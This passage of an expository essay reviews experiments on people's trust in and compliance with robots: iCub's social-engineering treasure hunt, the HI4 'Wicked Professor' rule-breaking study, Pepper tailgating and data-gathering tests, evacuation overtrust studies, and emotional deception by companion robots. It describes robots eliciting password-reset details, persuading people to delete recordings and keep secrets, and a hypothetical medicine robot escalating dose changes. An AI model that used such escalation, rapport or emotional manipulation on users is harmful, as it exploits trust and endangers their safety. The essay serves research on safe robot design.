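*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment modelled on social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into giving up information or access. The experiment followed a scheme by the hacker Kevin Mitnick, in which the attacker researches the target, builds trust and rapport, and then exploits that trust. This was the treasure hunt with a reliable iCub, whose 61 players later served as the comparison for the faulty version. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the details.

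In the first stage, iCub made three to five minutes of small talk that the players had not been told to expect. It asked for their date and place of birth, their boss's name, their pet's name, their Facebook username and other details that people use to reset passwords. A hidden experimenter timed its lines, and the script gave players no chance to ask questions of their own. Of the 61 players, 92% answered every question, including those who had seemed, from their questionnaires, hard to manipulate. When iCub asked them to come closer, their average distance from it fell from 1.48 metres to 0.57. Those who then walked off to write down their Facebook username came back to about the same distance without being asked again.

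The second stage was the egg hunt, in which iCub's hints were always correct. Players asked for 17 hints on average. After failing to find the first egg where iCub had pointed, some went straight back for another hint and others searched elsewhere on their own. By the fifth egg, everyone still playing went straight back. Aroyo sees this as growing trust. However, the eggs were also getting harder to find and time was running out, and players had good reason to ask for more hints because all the earlier ones had been right.

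The 37 players who found all five eggs had each won €7.50. In the third stage, iCub offered them the double-or-nothing bet, which depended on finding a sixth egg, and said it thought they should try. All 37 accepted, on average about a second before iCub finished speaking (its words also appeared on a screen). Only 16 found the egg. At that rate, the bet was worth about €6.50 on average, a euro less than keeping the prize, although Aroyo paid everyone €15 afterwards. When asked whether iCub had influenced their decision, 62% said yes and 24% said no.

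The study's design can't show that the first two stages led people to accept the bet in the third, although the sequence resembles a complete confidence trick. No group got the offer from a plain screen, or from a robot that had skipped the small talk and the hints. The 15 people who finished the hunt with Aroyo and colleagues' faulty robot all gambled too. Because all 52 people accepted the bet, differences in trust or rapport can't explain who gambled. Some players said they were simply excited to keep playing, and the €7.50 at stake was a small sum.

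Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, included comparison groups, which the treasure hunt lacked. They measured how much risk people took in a computer game when alone, next to a silent robot, or next to a robot that urged them on. People took more risks when the robot urged them on, but the silent robot had no such effect. So a robot's encouragement can probably lead people to take more risks, even without a series of smaller requests first.

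The players who gambled and lost warmed to iCub the most. They liked it better afterwards, rated its ability higher and felt closer to it, while the winners changed less. Aroyo suggests they felt sorry for the childlike robot, which players judged to be about twelve years old on average. Only 21 players lost, and the questionnaires had many items, so the result may be due to chance. If the effect is real, losing by following a robot's advice doesn't reliably make people wary.

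### From a glass of water to the shredder

Aroyo's second experiment, "Wicked Professor", used a longer series of requests that became steadily harder to justify. Sixteen people in Japan believed they were assessing a robot as a schoolteacher. The robot, HI4, is an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, and the participants had already seen videos and articles about his achievements.

HI4 began by asking the participant to sit down and pour some water. It then asked them to change chairs, do some warm-up exercises and do 30 push-ups. Next, it asked for a pack of cards from another professor's box and a selfie in a room where signs forbade photographs. HI4 then explained that it wasn't supposed to do magic tricks or take photos, and needed help hiding this from the experimenter. It asked the participant to fetch a USB key, go behind a curtain that the experimenter had declared off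 limits, log in to a computer and run a program that appeared to delete the recordings. It then asked them to shred a folder of confidential documents, tidy up and keep it all secret. If a participant hesitated, HI4 asked again with a reason, and then begged.

Aroyo scored obedience from 0 to 100%, giving 100% for obeying at once and less each time HI4 had to repeat the request. The average was 90% for requests that the group considered socially appropriate and 75% for the seven that it considered inappropriate. When Aroyo instead classified requests by each person's own view, the averages were 89% and 82%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, though an analysis of 15 people could easily miss a real difference. People were also less willing to delete data or destroy documents than to do things they could undo.

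Everyone fetched the USB key, but most had not really thought about what it was for until HI4 sent them behind the curtain with it. A series of requests can get past someone's judgement in this way without changing her view of herself, because each step looks harmless and the purpose only becomes clear when she is already halfway through.

Afterwards, participants rated HI4's integrity lower than before, but they felt more rapport with it, and 56% kept its secret from the experimenter. Aroyo suggests that they felt closer to the robot because both sides had now broken the rules. A user may therefore still feel close to a robot, or even grow closer to it, after noticing that it is dishonest.

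Every participant got the requests in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether the pouring and the push-ups made people more likely to shred the documents. They might have shredded them for a robot with a famous professor's face even if that had been its first request. Aroyo considers authority the likely explanation and suggests repeating the study with a robot that doesn't resemble a particular person.

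### Odd requests without a build-up

A 2015 study at the University of Hertfordshire suggests that a robot may not need to start with small requests, at least in an experiment. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues revisit their study in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a real house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, who was out. The friend's robot asked each visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. It then supplied the password for the friend's account. For half the visitors, the robot had already shown it was faulty by getting their choices wrong and driving in the wrong direction.

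The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports 89.4% compliance. That figure matches 143 out of 160 requests, but no whole number of people out of 40. Aroyo's thesis reports that 90% of the visitors disposed of the letters and all of them logged in to the laptop, which would leave 27 of the 40 pouring the juice. People therefore refused the juice request most often, and it was the one that caused immediate, visible damage.

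Visitors to the house in Salem and colleagues' study rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, yet they complied with it just as often. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers frequently treat compliance as a behavioural measure of trust, so this result matters for interpreting the whole field. When asked to explain themselves, 26 of the 40 visitors gave answers that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot", meaning that they had just followed instructions. Six expressed regret.

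Researchers in Ghent tested one such request outside the laboratory. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky, which worked with Ghent University, announced the results in *Social exposure* (2019), and *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) gives the numbers. The team placed a Pepper robot in a building with a public library on its lower floors, by the entrance to a secured area where staff had strict instructions to let nobody in. The robot asked passers-by to hold the door. Of 20 people, eight let it in, eight ignored it and four challenged it. Later the team put Pepper there at lunchtime with a pizza box, and it got in on all of about a dozen attempts.

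Pepper didn't make a smaller request first in either version. The difference was that it now had an obvious job to do and no free hand for the door. This fits an explanation based on authority, or at least a recognisable role, better than one based on consistency. The plain robot's 40% is also far below the laboratory figures.

The second Ghent test did proceed in steps. Five people thought they were evaluating Pepper's conversation in Dutch, and a researcher left each of them alone with the robot. In one chat, Pepper remarked that it would love to cycle but had no legs, and asked whether the person had a car. It then asked what make the car was and whether it had been their first. It guessed the person's age from the answer, and the person confirmed the guess and added a full date of birth. Each question followed naturally from the last, and none would have seemed worth refusing. According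 to Kaspersky, Pepper collected about one personal detail a minute from all but one participant. A hidden operator was speaking through the robot, though a robot with a language model could plausibly manage the same small talk by itself.

In the third test, four people acting as trainee office cleaners took instructions from Pepper. All four plugged a stray USB stick into a laptop, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed the robot its contents. Wolfert and colleagues urge caution because the group was tiny and participants may have obeyed the robot because they saw it as representing the experimenter.

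### Where the human pattern fails to appear

If robots could use the same persuasion techniques that work between people, the door-in-the-face technique should work for them too. The asker makes an extreme request first, expecting a refusal, and then makes a modest one. The smaller request looks like a concession, and people tend to make one in return. Both requests have to come from the same person. When Cialdini and colleagues had someone else make the second request in one of their 1975 experiments, only about 10% of people agreed, compared with about 32% of those who heard only the modest request.

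Büttner and colleagues tried this with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. The robot asked 53 passers-by to help international students for two hours a week over two years. If they said no, it asked them to help once, for two hours. Another 49 people got only the second request. Earlier studies had used human askers:

| | Agreed to the extreme request | Agreed to either request | Agreed when asked only for the small one |
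|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues, three experiments | 0–8% | 50–54% | 17–33% |
| Genschow and colleagues, a later replication | 5% | 54% | 25% |
| Büttner and colleagues, with a robot | 25% | 42% | 51% |

When humans did the asking, starting with an extreme request made people about 1.6 to 3 times as likely to agree to a small one, depending on the experiment. The same tactic made no significant difference for the robot, and agreement was slightly lower. Only 9 of the 40 people who refused the extreme request accepted the small one. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 51%, because the most willing quarter had already agreed to the two years and so weren't in this group.

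That quarter is the strangest part of the result. Several participants said they had answered yes or no at random, just to test the speech recognition. They didn't expect the conversation to have any consequences and felt no obligation to keep a promise to the robot. The request was also more pleasant than the original request to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre, and the local university is popular. The study is therefore weak evidence that people don't reciprocate with robots, and better evidence that a spoken yes to a robot can mean very little. This is a problem for any theory that assumes the first yes commits the person.

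Other findings on reciprocity are mixed. Büttner and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogg in which people spent more time helping a computer agent that had helped them. In another, by Sandoval and colleagues, a robot asked people for a small favour during a game of rock-paper-scissors and gave some of them extra money in return. When it later asked for help with a second task, the people it had paid helped less than those it had not.

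Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, had 135 people play a ten-minute guessing game with Misty, a small robot with big eyes and a child's voice. Misty then asked them to stand up and walk around during a five-minute break. Misty told half of them that doing so would make it happy, and the other half that research showed health benefits. People who heard the emotional appeal stayed on their feet for 207 seconds on average, compared with 164 for those who heard about the health benefits.

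The first 66 participants came back a week later for the same game and a similar request. They were active for about a minute less than the first time, whichever appeal Misty used, and the number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. Their sense of closeness and companionship hardly changed. Average attachment, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 4.33 to 4.04. Xu and colleagues tested only for a rise, so they report no increase, but their figures would support calling it a fall. The researchers then dropped the second session for the remaining participants.

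Xu and colleagues suggest that people complied less in the second week because the novelty had worn off and because they may have felt less need to be polite to a robot they had already met. Politeness would therefore predict less compliance on a second visit, whereas a desire to be consistent would lead someone who stood up for Misty in the first week to stand up again. But Misty repeated its request without making it any bigger, and nobody met it for the first time in the second week for comparison. The result does count against the assumption that compliance builds up by itself as long as the robot keeps visiting.

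### From an hour in the laboratory to months at home

The most serious objection to this research is that people may be trusting the experimenter rather than the robot. A volunteer in a university building can assume that the letters are fake, the plant is expendable and somebody has checked the robot. Eight of Salem's 40 participants mentioned the experiment when explaining why they complied. Salem and colleagues never asked about this directly, so they think the true number may be higher. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and a few brought up Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because a scientist told them to.

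Some evidence counts against the objection. In Wicked Professor, people broke rules that the experimenter had just explained to them in person, and more than half then kept quiet about it. They may still have guessed that the robot's requests were part of the test. The staff at the Ghent entrance are a better example because they were passing through their own workplace, and 40% of them still held the door.

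The objection may also matter less than it seems, because people at home can trust the people who provide a robot, much as participants trust experimenters. The woman's daughter may have bought the robot or her doctor's surgery may have recommended it, so she can reasonably assume that somebody made sure it was safe. One of Salem's participants made this assumption explicitly, saying that you trust that the robot "has been programmed appropriately". The assumption is usually correct in a laboratory, because an ethics board has approved the study, but a home user has no such board to protect her.

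Low stakes limit what these experiments can show. No review board would let researchers test whether a robot can talk someone into taking the wrong dose, so they use requests involving letters, eggs and USB sticks. Aroyo's thesis cites work by Sembroski and colleagues, in which people tended to follow a robot's unimportant requests but not important ones, such as making a medical diagnosis or talking to patients. This suggests that people would be more careful about requests involving tablets than about ones involving orange juice. However, the thesis also cites the Hofling hospital experiment, in which almost every nurse accepted a telephone order for an overdose of an unauthorised drug because the caller said he was a doctor. A robot may not have as much authority as a person claiming to be a doctor.

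The encounters with robots in these studies were all short, and the longest gap between two of them was a week. Salem's participants also said that the novelty had completely absorbed them, and novelty wears off. None of the studies followed a robot that gradually made larger requests over weeks in someone's home. The effect there could be weaker, since politeness fades and people get bored, or stronger, since the robot would have hundreds of small agreements to build on instead of one or two. Salem and colleagues call for long-term studies in homes, and ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake.

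### The sequence with a medicine robot

Suppose the woman's robot starts by asking how she slept, and she tells it. A few weeks later it asks her to read out her blood pressure each morning. Then it asks whether she could take the evening tablet half an hour later, so that it doesn't clash with her television programme. After that it suggests leaving out a vitamin pill she never liked. By the time it suggests taking half a blood-pressure tablet, she has already changed the timing of one medicine and dropped the vitamin on its advice.

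If the wish to be consistent matters here, the vitamin pill is probably the important step. Before agreeing to it, she could have told the robot, and herself, that she never changes her pills without asking the pharmacist. Afterwards she can no longer truthfully say so, and the new request closely resembles one she has already agreed to. The morning questions commit her less, but they give the robot details that make its later suggestions sound well informed. As with the USB key, each step has an innocent explanation at the time.

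The evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others. People readily give robots personal information and do odd things when a robot asks. Lee and Liang's result suggests that making a small request first can help a robot get agreement to a larger one. But Xu's participants became less willing to comply after a week, and people in Goslar said yes to a robot without meaning it. A woman who is tired of the robot by the third month might ignore all its suggestions, including the good ones. Or she might accept the half tablet on the first day, without any smaller requests before it, if the robot seemed to speak for her doctor.

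These possibilities call for different precautions. If the steps matter, having the robot ask her to confirm each change won't reveal the problem, because each change is small. Someone would have to compare her current routine with the original prescription. If authority matters more, it would help to make clear from the start that the robot has no medical role. A study could safely test which matters more by using a harmless routine, such as stretching. One group would get small changes over several weeks and then a large one, while another would get only the large one after living with the same robot for the same time.

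Salem and colleagues give an example in which the requests do not escalate. A malfunctioning robot reminds a person with dementia to take the same scheduled dose several times, and the person takes it each time. Each request is identical to one the person has rightly followed for months, so nothing in its size or wording would show that they should refuse this time.

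## Why people follow a robot that is wrong

The person with dementia who takes every repeated dose does so because she believes it is due, not as a favour to the robot. The visitors who poured orange juice into a plant could see that the request was odd, but wrong information often looks exactly like right information. The user can then catch the mistake only if she has another source to compare it with.

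### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Researchers divide automation bias errors into commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came. If a robot announces a user's evening tablet at noon and she takes it, although the box says "evening", she makes a commission error. If nobody enters her new antibiotic into the robot's schedule and she misses doses because no reminder comes, she makes an omission error.

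Much of the early research comes from aviation, and it shows that experts make these errors too. In one experiment, every pilot who got a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people what they would do if a robot were wrong.

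Omission errors are probably harder to catch at home. The woman or a visitor might question a wrong prompt, but if the robot has lost half her schedule, they can't easily tell a missed reminder from a time when nothing was due.

### How reliable service reduces checking

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people, averaging about 26 years old, to imagine spending 28 days on safari while a robot fed their cat. Every day they chose between a jungle excursion, which came with an entertaining video, and a dull drive to a village where they could check whether the cat had eaten. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

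| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats had died. People who owned a real pet did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant.

Before the trip, some participants had watched the robot botch a feeding or had read bad reviews of it. Those who saw the bad demonstration started with an average trust of 3.5, and those who saw a good one started at 6.5. After a week of successful feedings, the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the demonstration nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked or how many cats died. A warning in a robot's manual may therefore do little once the robot has worked well for a week.

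The drop in checking was fairly small, though. Participants already skipped checking on more than half the days in the first week, when the robot had hardly any record, so growing trust can explain only some of the deaths. They also had to give up an excursion to check, whereas the woman with the medicine robot needs only a minute to read the pharmacist's list. It is sensible to check a reliable robot less often, since one that needs checking every time saves no work, but it is a mistake to treat three good weeks as proof that the fourth will be good too.

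People can also lose the ability to do the task themselves. Ullrich and colleagues mention an Airbus A320 that crashed because its pilots had relied so heavily on the autopilot that they could no longer fly the plane by hand. If the woman leaves her tablets to the robot for a year, she might forget how to sort a week's supply and which tablet goes with which meal. She might then suspect an error but be unable to find it.

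Automation researchers have found that people monitor a machine better when its reliability varies than when it stays constant. This finding is hard for designers to apply, because nobody would want to make a medicine robot less reliable just to keep its user alert.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots used a staged fire. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports the main results, and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. Nobody told them there would be an emergency. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

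The main experiment had 26 participants. For half of them, the robot went straight to the conference room. For the others, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot.

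The other 16 people met a robot that behaved worse. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists three versions: a broken robot, an immobilised one (five people) and one that gave incorrect guidance (six people). Sometimes the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance version, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the other 16 must have done so too.

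The 26 may have acted reasonably. The smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, and an emergency robot might well lead them to a better way out. Its earlier detour was evidence that it was bad at finding a conference room, but that may have little bearing on whether it could find the exits. The result therefore shows that people still followed the robot in one task after it had performed poorly in another. The dark room is a better test of overtrust because the robot's advice there looked wrong at the time, but only six people faced it.

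The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* gives several explanations from the researchers. Participants may have felt no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment, which is the familiar problem of trust in the experimenter. They were also young and perhaps more trusting of technology than most people. Wagner adds that they gave the emergency low scores for realism, concentrated on the robot and mostly failed to notice the exit sign. Participants who never saw the sign could not have weighed it against the robot's advice.

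*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a later virtual-reality design that tries to rule out the possibility that participants follow the robot because they feel obliged to. The robot encourages people to explore a virtual building on their own and explains that they can leave by any exit. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. A simulated shooting then begins, and the robot tries to lead the participant to a distant exit near the gunman while other characters escape through closer ones. The paper does not report how many people follow the robot.

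### Where the evacuation result holds and where it doesn't

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues also set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with a physical robot. About 95% of participants followed the robot to a distant and less familiar exit. Wagner worked on both this study and the first one, so this is not an independent replication. Its main figure is also a measure of how many people follow a robot at all, rather than how many follow one they have just seen fail.

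Other results are much lower. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites a physical experiment by another group in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. He also describes an online simulation in which some participants saw the robot make a mistake and some saw a crowd running the other way. The percentages who followed were:

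| | No mistake, no crowd | Mistake, no crowd | No mistake, crowd | Mistake and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the person to the exit | 75% | 60% | 45% | under 12% |
| Robots along the route point the way | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

People in this simulation considered the robot's mistake, but they gave even more weight to what the crowd did. Like someone living alone, participants in the smoke-filled building had no crowd to watch.

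Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, also found that people lost trust in a robot after it made errors. Online participants went through two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. A good guide reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a poor one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. After poor guidance, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53%, and most of those who reported no trust stopped using it.

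However, the researchers had already dropped several kinds of failure after pilot tests, because people didn't notice them quickly enough. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall, and people didn't understand that it had failed. The drop in trust is therefore a reaction to failures chosen because they were easy to see. Bad advice about a dose would be harder to notice, like the robot's repeated search.

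It isn't clear why people forgave the physical robot and not the virtual one. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger makes people rely on a robot more, perhaps because doing so lets them share responsibility for the outcome. But the participants in the building didn't find the emergency very realistic, which counts against this explanation. The tasks also differed. The virtual guide failed at finding an exit and then offered to find another one, whereas the physical robot failed at finding a meeting room. Wagner acknowledges that attempts to confirm his group's simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success.

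In another set of online evacuations, Wagner's group had the robot apologise for a slow route or promise to do better. More people followed the robot when it gave these messages just before they chose an exit than when it gave them right after the mistake. A promise gives people no evidence that the robot has improved, so a well-timed one could lead them to trust it again without good reason.

### When the robot contradicts the user's memory

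In the medication study by Wang and colleagues, viewers watched a video in which a robot announced the medicine at 4 p.m., but the user remembered 5 p.m. Most viewers sided with the robot. It was a Furhat, a talking head with a projected face, shown from the user's point of view.

There were four versions of the video. The warm robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured, while the curt one gave only the necessary information. When the user questioned the time, one version of each robot just repeated it. The other went through its records and mentioned an iPad on the family's shared account. Among viewers who chose one of the two times, the numbers who followed the robot were:

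| | Curt robot | Warm robot |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 of 40 (68%) | 34 of 43 (79%) |
| Explanation | 24 of 42 (57%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Compliance was about 11 percentage points higher with a warm robot and about 11 points lower with an explanation. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study rules out a dramatic effect of warmth or explanation, but with only about 40 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of about 11 points.

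The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. The share who blamed the user fell from half to 22%, and the share who thought someone else had changed the robot's information rose from 5% to 35%. Of the 63 viewers who blamed the user, 55 accepted the time the robot gave, compared with 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot and 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed the information. So an explanation may help by giving people a specific reason to doubt the robot, although about a third of those who suspected interference still accepted its answer.

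Viewers' trust ratings poorly predicted whether they followed the robot or the user's memory. On a scale from 0 to 7, viewers who followed the robot rated its reliability and competence at 4.68 on average, compared with 4.25 among those who followed the user's memory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) suggests that a robot's manner can matter more when people work with it. Participants and a robot took turns searching an outdoor area for coded cubes. The participants then solved puzzles after seeing the robot's recommended answers, without finding out who was right. According to the paper's title, people trust a robot that pays attention to them even if it is wrong.

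Wang's viewers also had no memory of their own to compare with the robot's claim. They only heard that the user remembered 5 p.m. Someone who clearly remembers the pharmacist saying "five o'clock" might resist the robot more, while someone who has relied on the robot for a year might resist less. The study also doesn't show whether a robot can change what people remember. A user who accepts the robot's time but still remembers the other one can ask the pharmacist about it later, but she would lose that chance if the robot had given her a false memory.

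### Whether a physical body makes overtrust worse

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot's physical presence makes people more likely to accept its wrong advice. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. The robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

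In the first experiment, 66 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot and 69 with an animated version projected at the same size. Participants changed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. The physical robot seemed slightly more intelligent than the projected one, but people were not significantly more likely to follow it.

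The second experiment took place online with 423 people and three virtual robots. Participants changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with the humanoid, 69% with a machine-like robot that talked in the same way, and 65% with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is below chance. This can happen because people who are usually right will give up more right answers than wrong ones if they yield to random objections.

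Participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not learn that its advice was worthless. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an uncertain answer made sense given that belief, but they were wrong to assume the robot was competent without evidence. People also changed their answers more often when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who switched. After switching, they were no more confident than before.

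Holbrook and colleagues cite earlier findings that suggest the opposite. Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to obey a robot's odd suggestions, such as throwing books in the trash, when it was in the room than when it was on a screen. Other studies have found physical robots more persuasive than virtual characters, but not consistently. In the paper on their virtual-reality design, Holbrook and colleagues also state that people in staged emergencies followed physically humanlike robots more.

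These results may differ because a body makes a robot harder to refuse without making its statements more believable. Refusing a request from something standing in front of you can feel rude, but a robot's body doesn't help you remember a symbol on a picture. This is only a guess, because no single experiment has compared the two kinds of influence. Holbrook and colleagues offer other possible explanations, including that both versions of their robot were so humanlike that physical presence made little further difference. Their 95% confidence interval for how much a body changed the effect of the robot's disagreement is also wide, running from about a quarter to more than three times the odds, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

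The evacuation studies can't settle the question either, because the online version lacked real smoke and a real building as well as a physical robot.

A body could also matter because people might move where it directs them. *If I Can See You* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions about virtual bodies that would appear in their surroundings. Several expected to trust such a companion more. One participant said that a human-scale body would help, and another said that it "feels more present and transparent". Participants also recognized that wrong directions could lead someone down a flight of stairs or onto private land, particularly in an unfamiliar place. The interviews record expectations about virtual companions and don't show how people would act with a robot.

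Current evidence suggests that a machine can lead people into error even without a body. People deferred to a text box about two-thirds of the time. A humanlike shape or physical presence may strengthen this effect, especially when a robot asks for a favour or leads the way, but nobody has measured by how much for companion robots at home.

### Users with fewer ways to check

Most of the people in these experiments were young or middle-aged. The cat owners were about 26 on average, the volunteers in the smoke were mostly students, and Wang's viewers averaged 41. Their overtrust therefore can't be explained as gullibility in old age. The older adults in Masala and Giorgi's review rightly trusted a robot significantly less after it made a medication error.

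People may differ in how many independent checks they have on a robot. Someone who remembers taking a tablet an hour ago can reject a repeated reminder, but someone with memory loss may not remember, and she has good reason to trust the robot's record over her own. She is usually right to believe the robot, and her family may have bought it so that she could rely on it. However, this also makes her less likely to notice on the rare day when it is wrong. Holbrook's results suggest what could happen then, since the participants who were least sure of their own answers gave way most often.

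Someone who lives alone also has nobody to point out that they have already taken their tablet, and someone with poor eyesight may be unable to check the printed label. These problems vary greatly from person to person. A woman of 85 may know her medicines very well, while a man of 60 who has had a stroke may be unable to follow a list.

A check also has to be independent of the robot. A pill organiser with a compartment for each day can show that today's tablets have gone, but only if the user filled it from the prescription, not from the robot's instructions. If the robot reads the label aloud, as Stretch 4 can help to do for Brian Marquis, the check will contain any mistake in the reading. A daughter on the phone with the original prescription in front of her would be an independent source.

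## How emotional companionship lowers a user's guard

The woman with the medicine robot may have every check she needs, including the pharmacist's list and a daughter she can phone, and still not use them. After a year of chatting with the robot every morning, she might feel that asking her daughter about the half tablet would be disloyal to the robot. There is little evidence on whether this happens with robots and much more on chatbots, but chatbots have no body, and the people who use them for company tend to be younger.

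### From a friendly manner to dependence

Lowering a user's guard would begin with expressive behaviour, such as a voice that rises at good news or a head that droops when the user mentions a bad night. People easily read feelings into such cues. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a classic experiment in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of plain triangles and circles. They also suggest that knowing a chatbot is a program may not stop people from responding as if it had a mind, because fluent language normally comes from a person.

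People can believe that a machine has agency, the ability to plan and act, without believing that it has experience, the ability to feel pain or pleasure. A user who overestimates what a robot can work out will tend to believe its advice about tablets. If she thinks the robot has feelings, she has a reason to follow its advice even when she doubts it, because she may not want to hurt them.

Over weeks, this can grow into attachment, a bond that would make losing the robot distressing. An attached user may tell the robot things she tells few other people, and she may become reluctant to question it. She might stop doubting it because she believes it cares about her and so wouldn't mislead her. Or she might still doubt it but keep quiet because questioning it feels unkind. If so, she might admit her doubt if her daughter asked her directly.

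Some chatbot users seem to feel responsible for the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the companion app Replika in which emotional dependence often involved seeing the chatbot as having needs that the user must look after. Yet *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), which analysed Reddit discussions, found that people valued chatbots partly because they impose no such burden. People may therefore be drawn to a companion because it makes no demands on them, and later come to feel obligated to it.

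The last step is emotional dependence, when the user feels she needs the companion and is distressed without it. This differs from reliance, since someone can rely on a robot for reminders without caring about it, or depend on its company while ignoring all its advice. Attachment lowers a user's guard only if it changes what she checks or accepts, and there is less evidence for this effect than for any other step.

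### One-sided bonds and emotional deception

In 2011 the roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned about "unidirectional emotional bonds" between people and social robots. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) summarises his argument that people need very little encouragement to become attached to a robot, even one whose behaviour does nothing to invite it. The bond is one-sided because the robot can't worry about the user in return. A robot would ring the doctor about an unsteady user only if its maker had designed it to, whereas a friend who noticed would have his own reasons to ring.

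Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write on robot ethics, raised the related problem of emotional deception. A robot that acts pleased or sad misrepresents its internal state, and its social behaviour suggests abilities it doesn't have. According to Van Maris and colleagues, the user might then put the robot's supposed wellbeing ahead of her own or other people's, or rely too much on the robot instead of using her own judgement. A designer who adds a cheerful voice just to make conversations pleasant may still give users a false belief about the robot.

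One reply is that a robot can give real comfort even if its feelings are simulated. Medicine has long tolerated some benevolent deception, as with placebos, and the Sharkeys themselves acknowledge that a robot can reduce isolation and give people more to talk about with one another. Another reply is that many users know they are dealing with a machine and may enjoy its sympathy much as people enjoy a character in a novel.

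Whether these replies succeed depends on whether the comfort requires the false belief. If the woman would enjoy her robot's greetings just as much after someone explained how they work, the deception does little harm and isn't the source of her comfort. If the explanation would spoil the greetings, her comfort depends on a belief she would reject if she understood them. This is harder to judge for people with dementia, because they may understand the explanation one day and not the next.

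Another worry is that a robot's comfort may replace human care. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, reviewed 248 publications on robots in the care of older people. The hazards they collected include deception about bonds that don't exist, carers withdrawing because a robot is available, and emotional needs being met only superficially. The opportunities include better wellbeing and more social connection. The review doesn't weigh the hazards against the opportunities or estimate how often either occurs, so it can't settle the arguments it presents.

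### Robot evidence: a talking humanoid and a robotic seal

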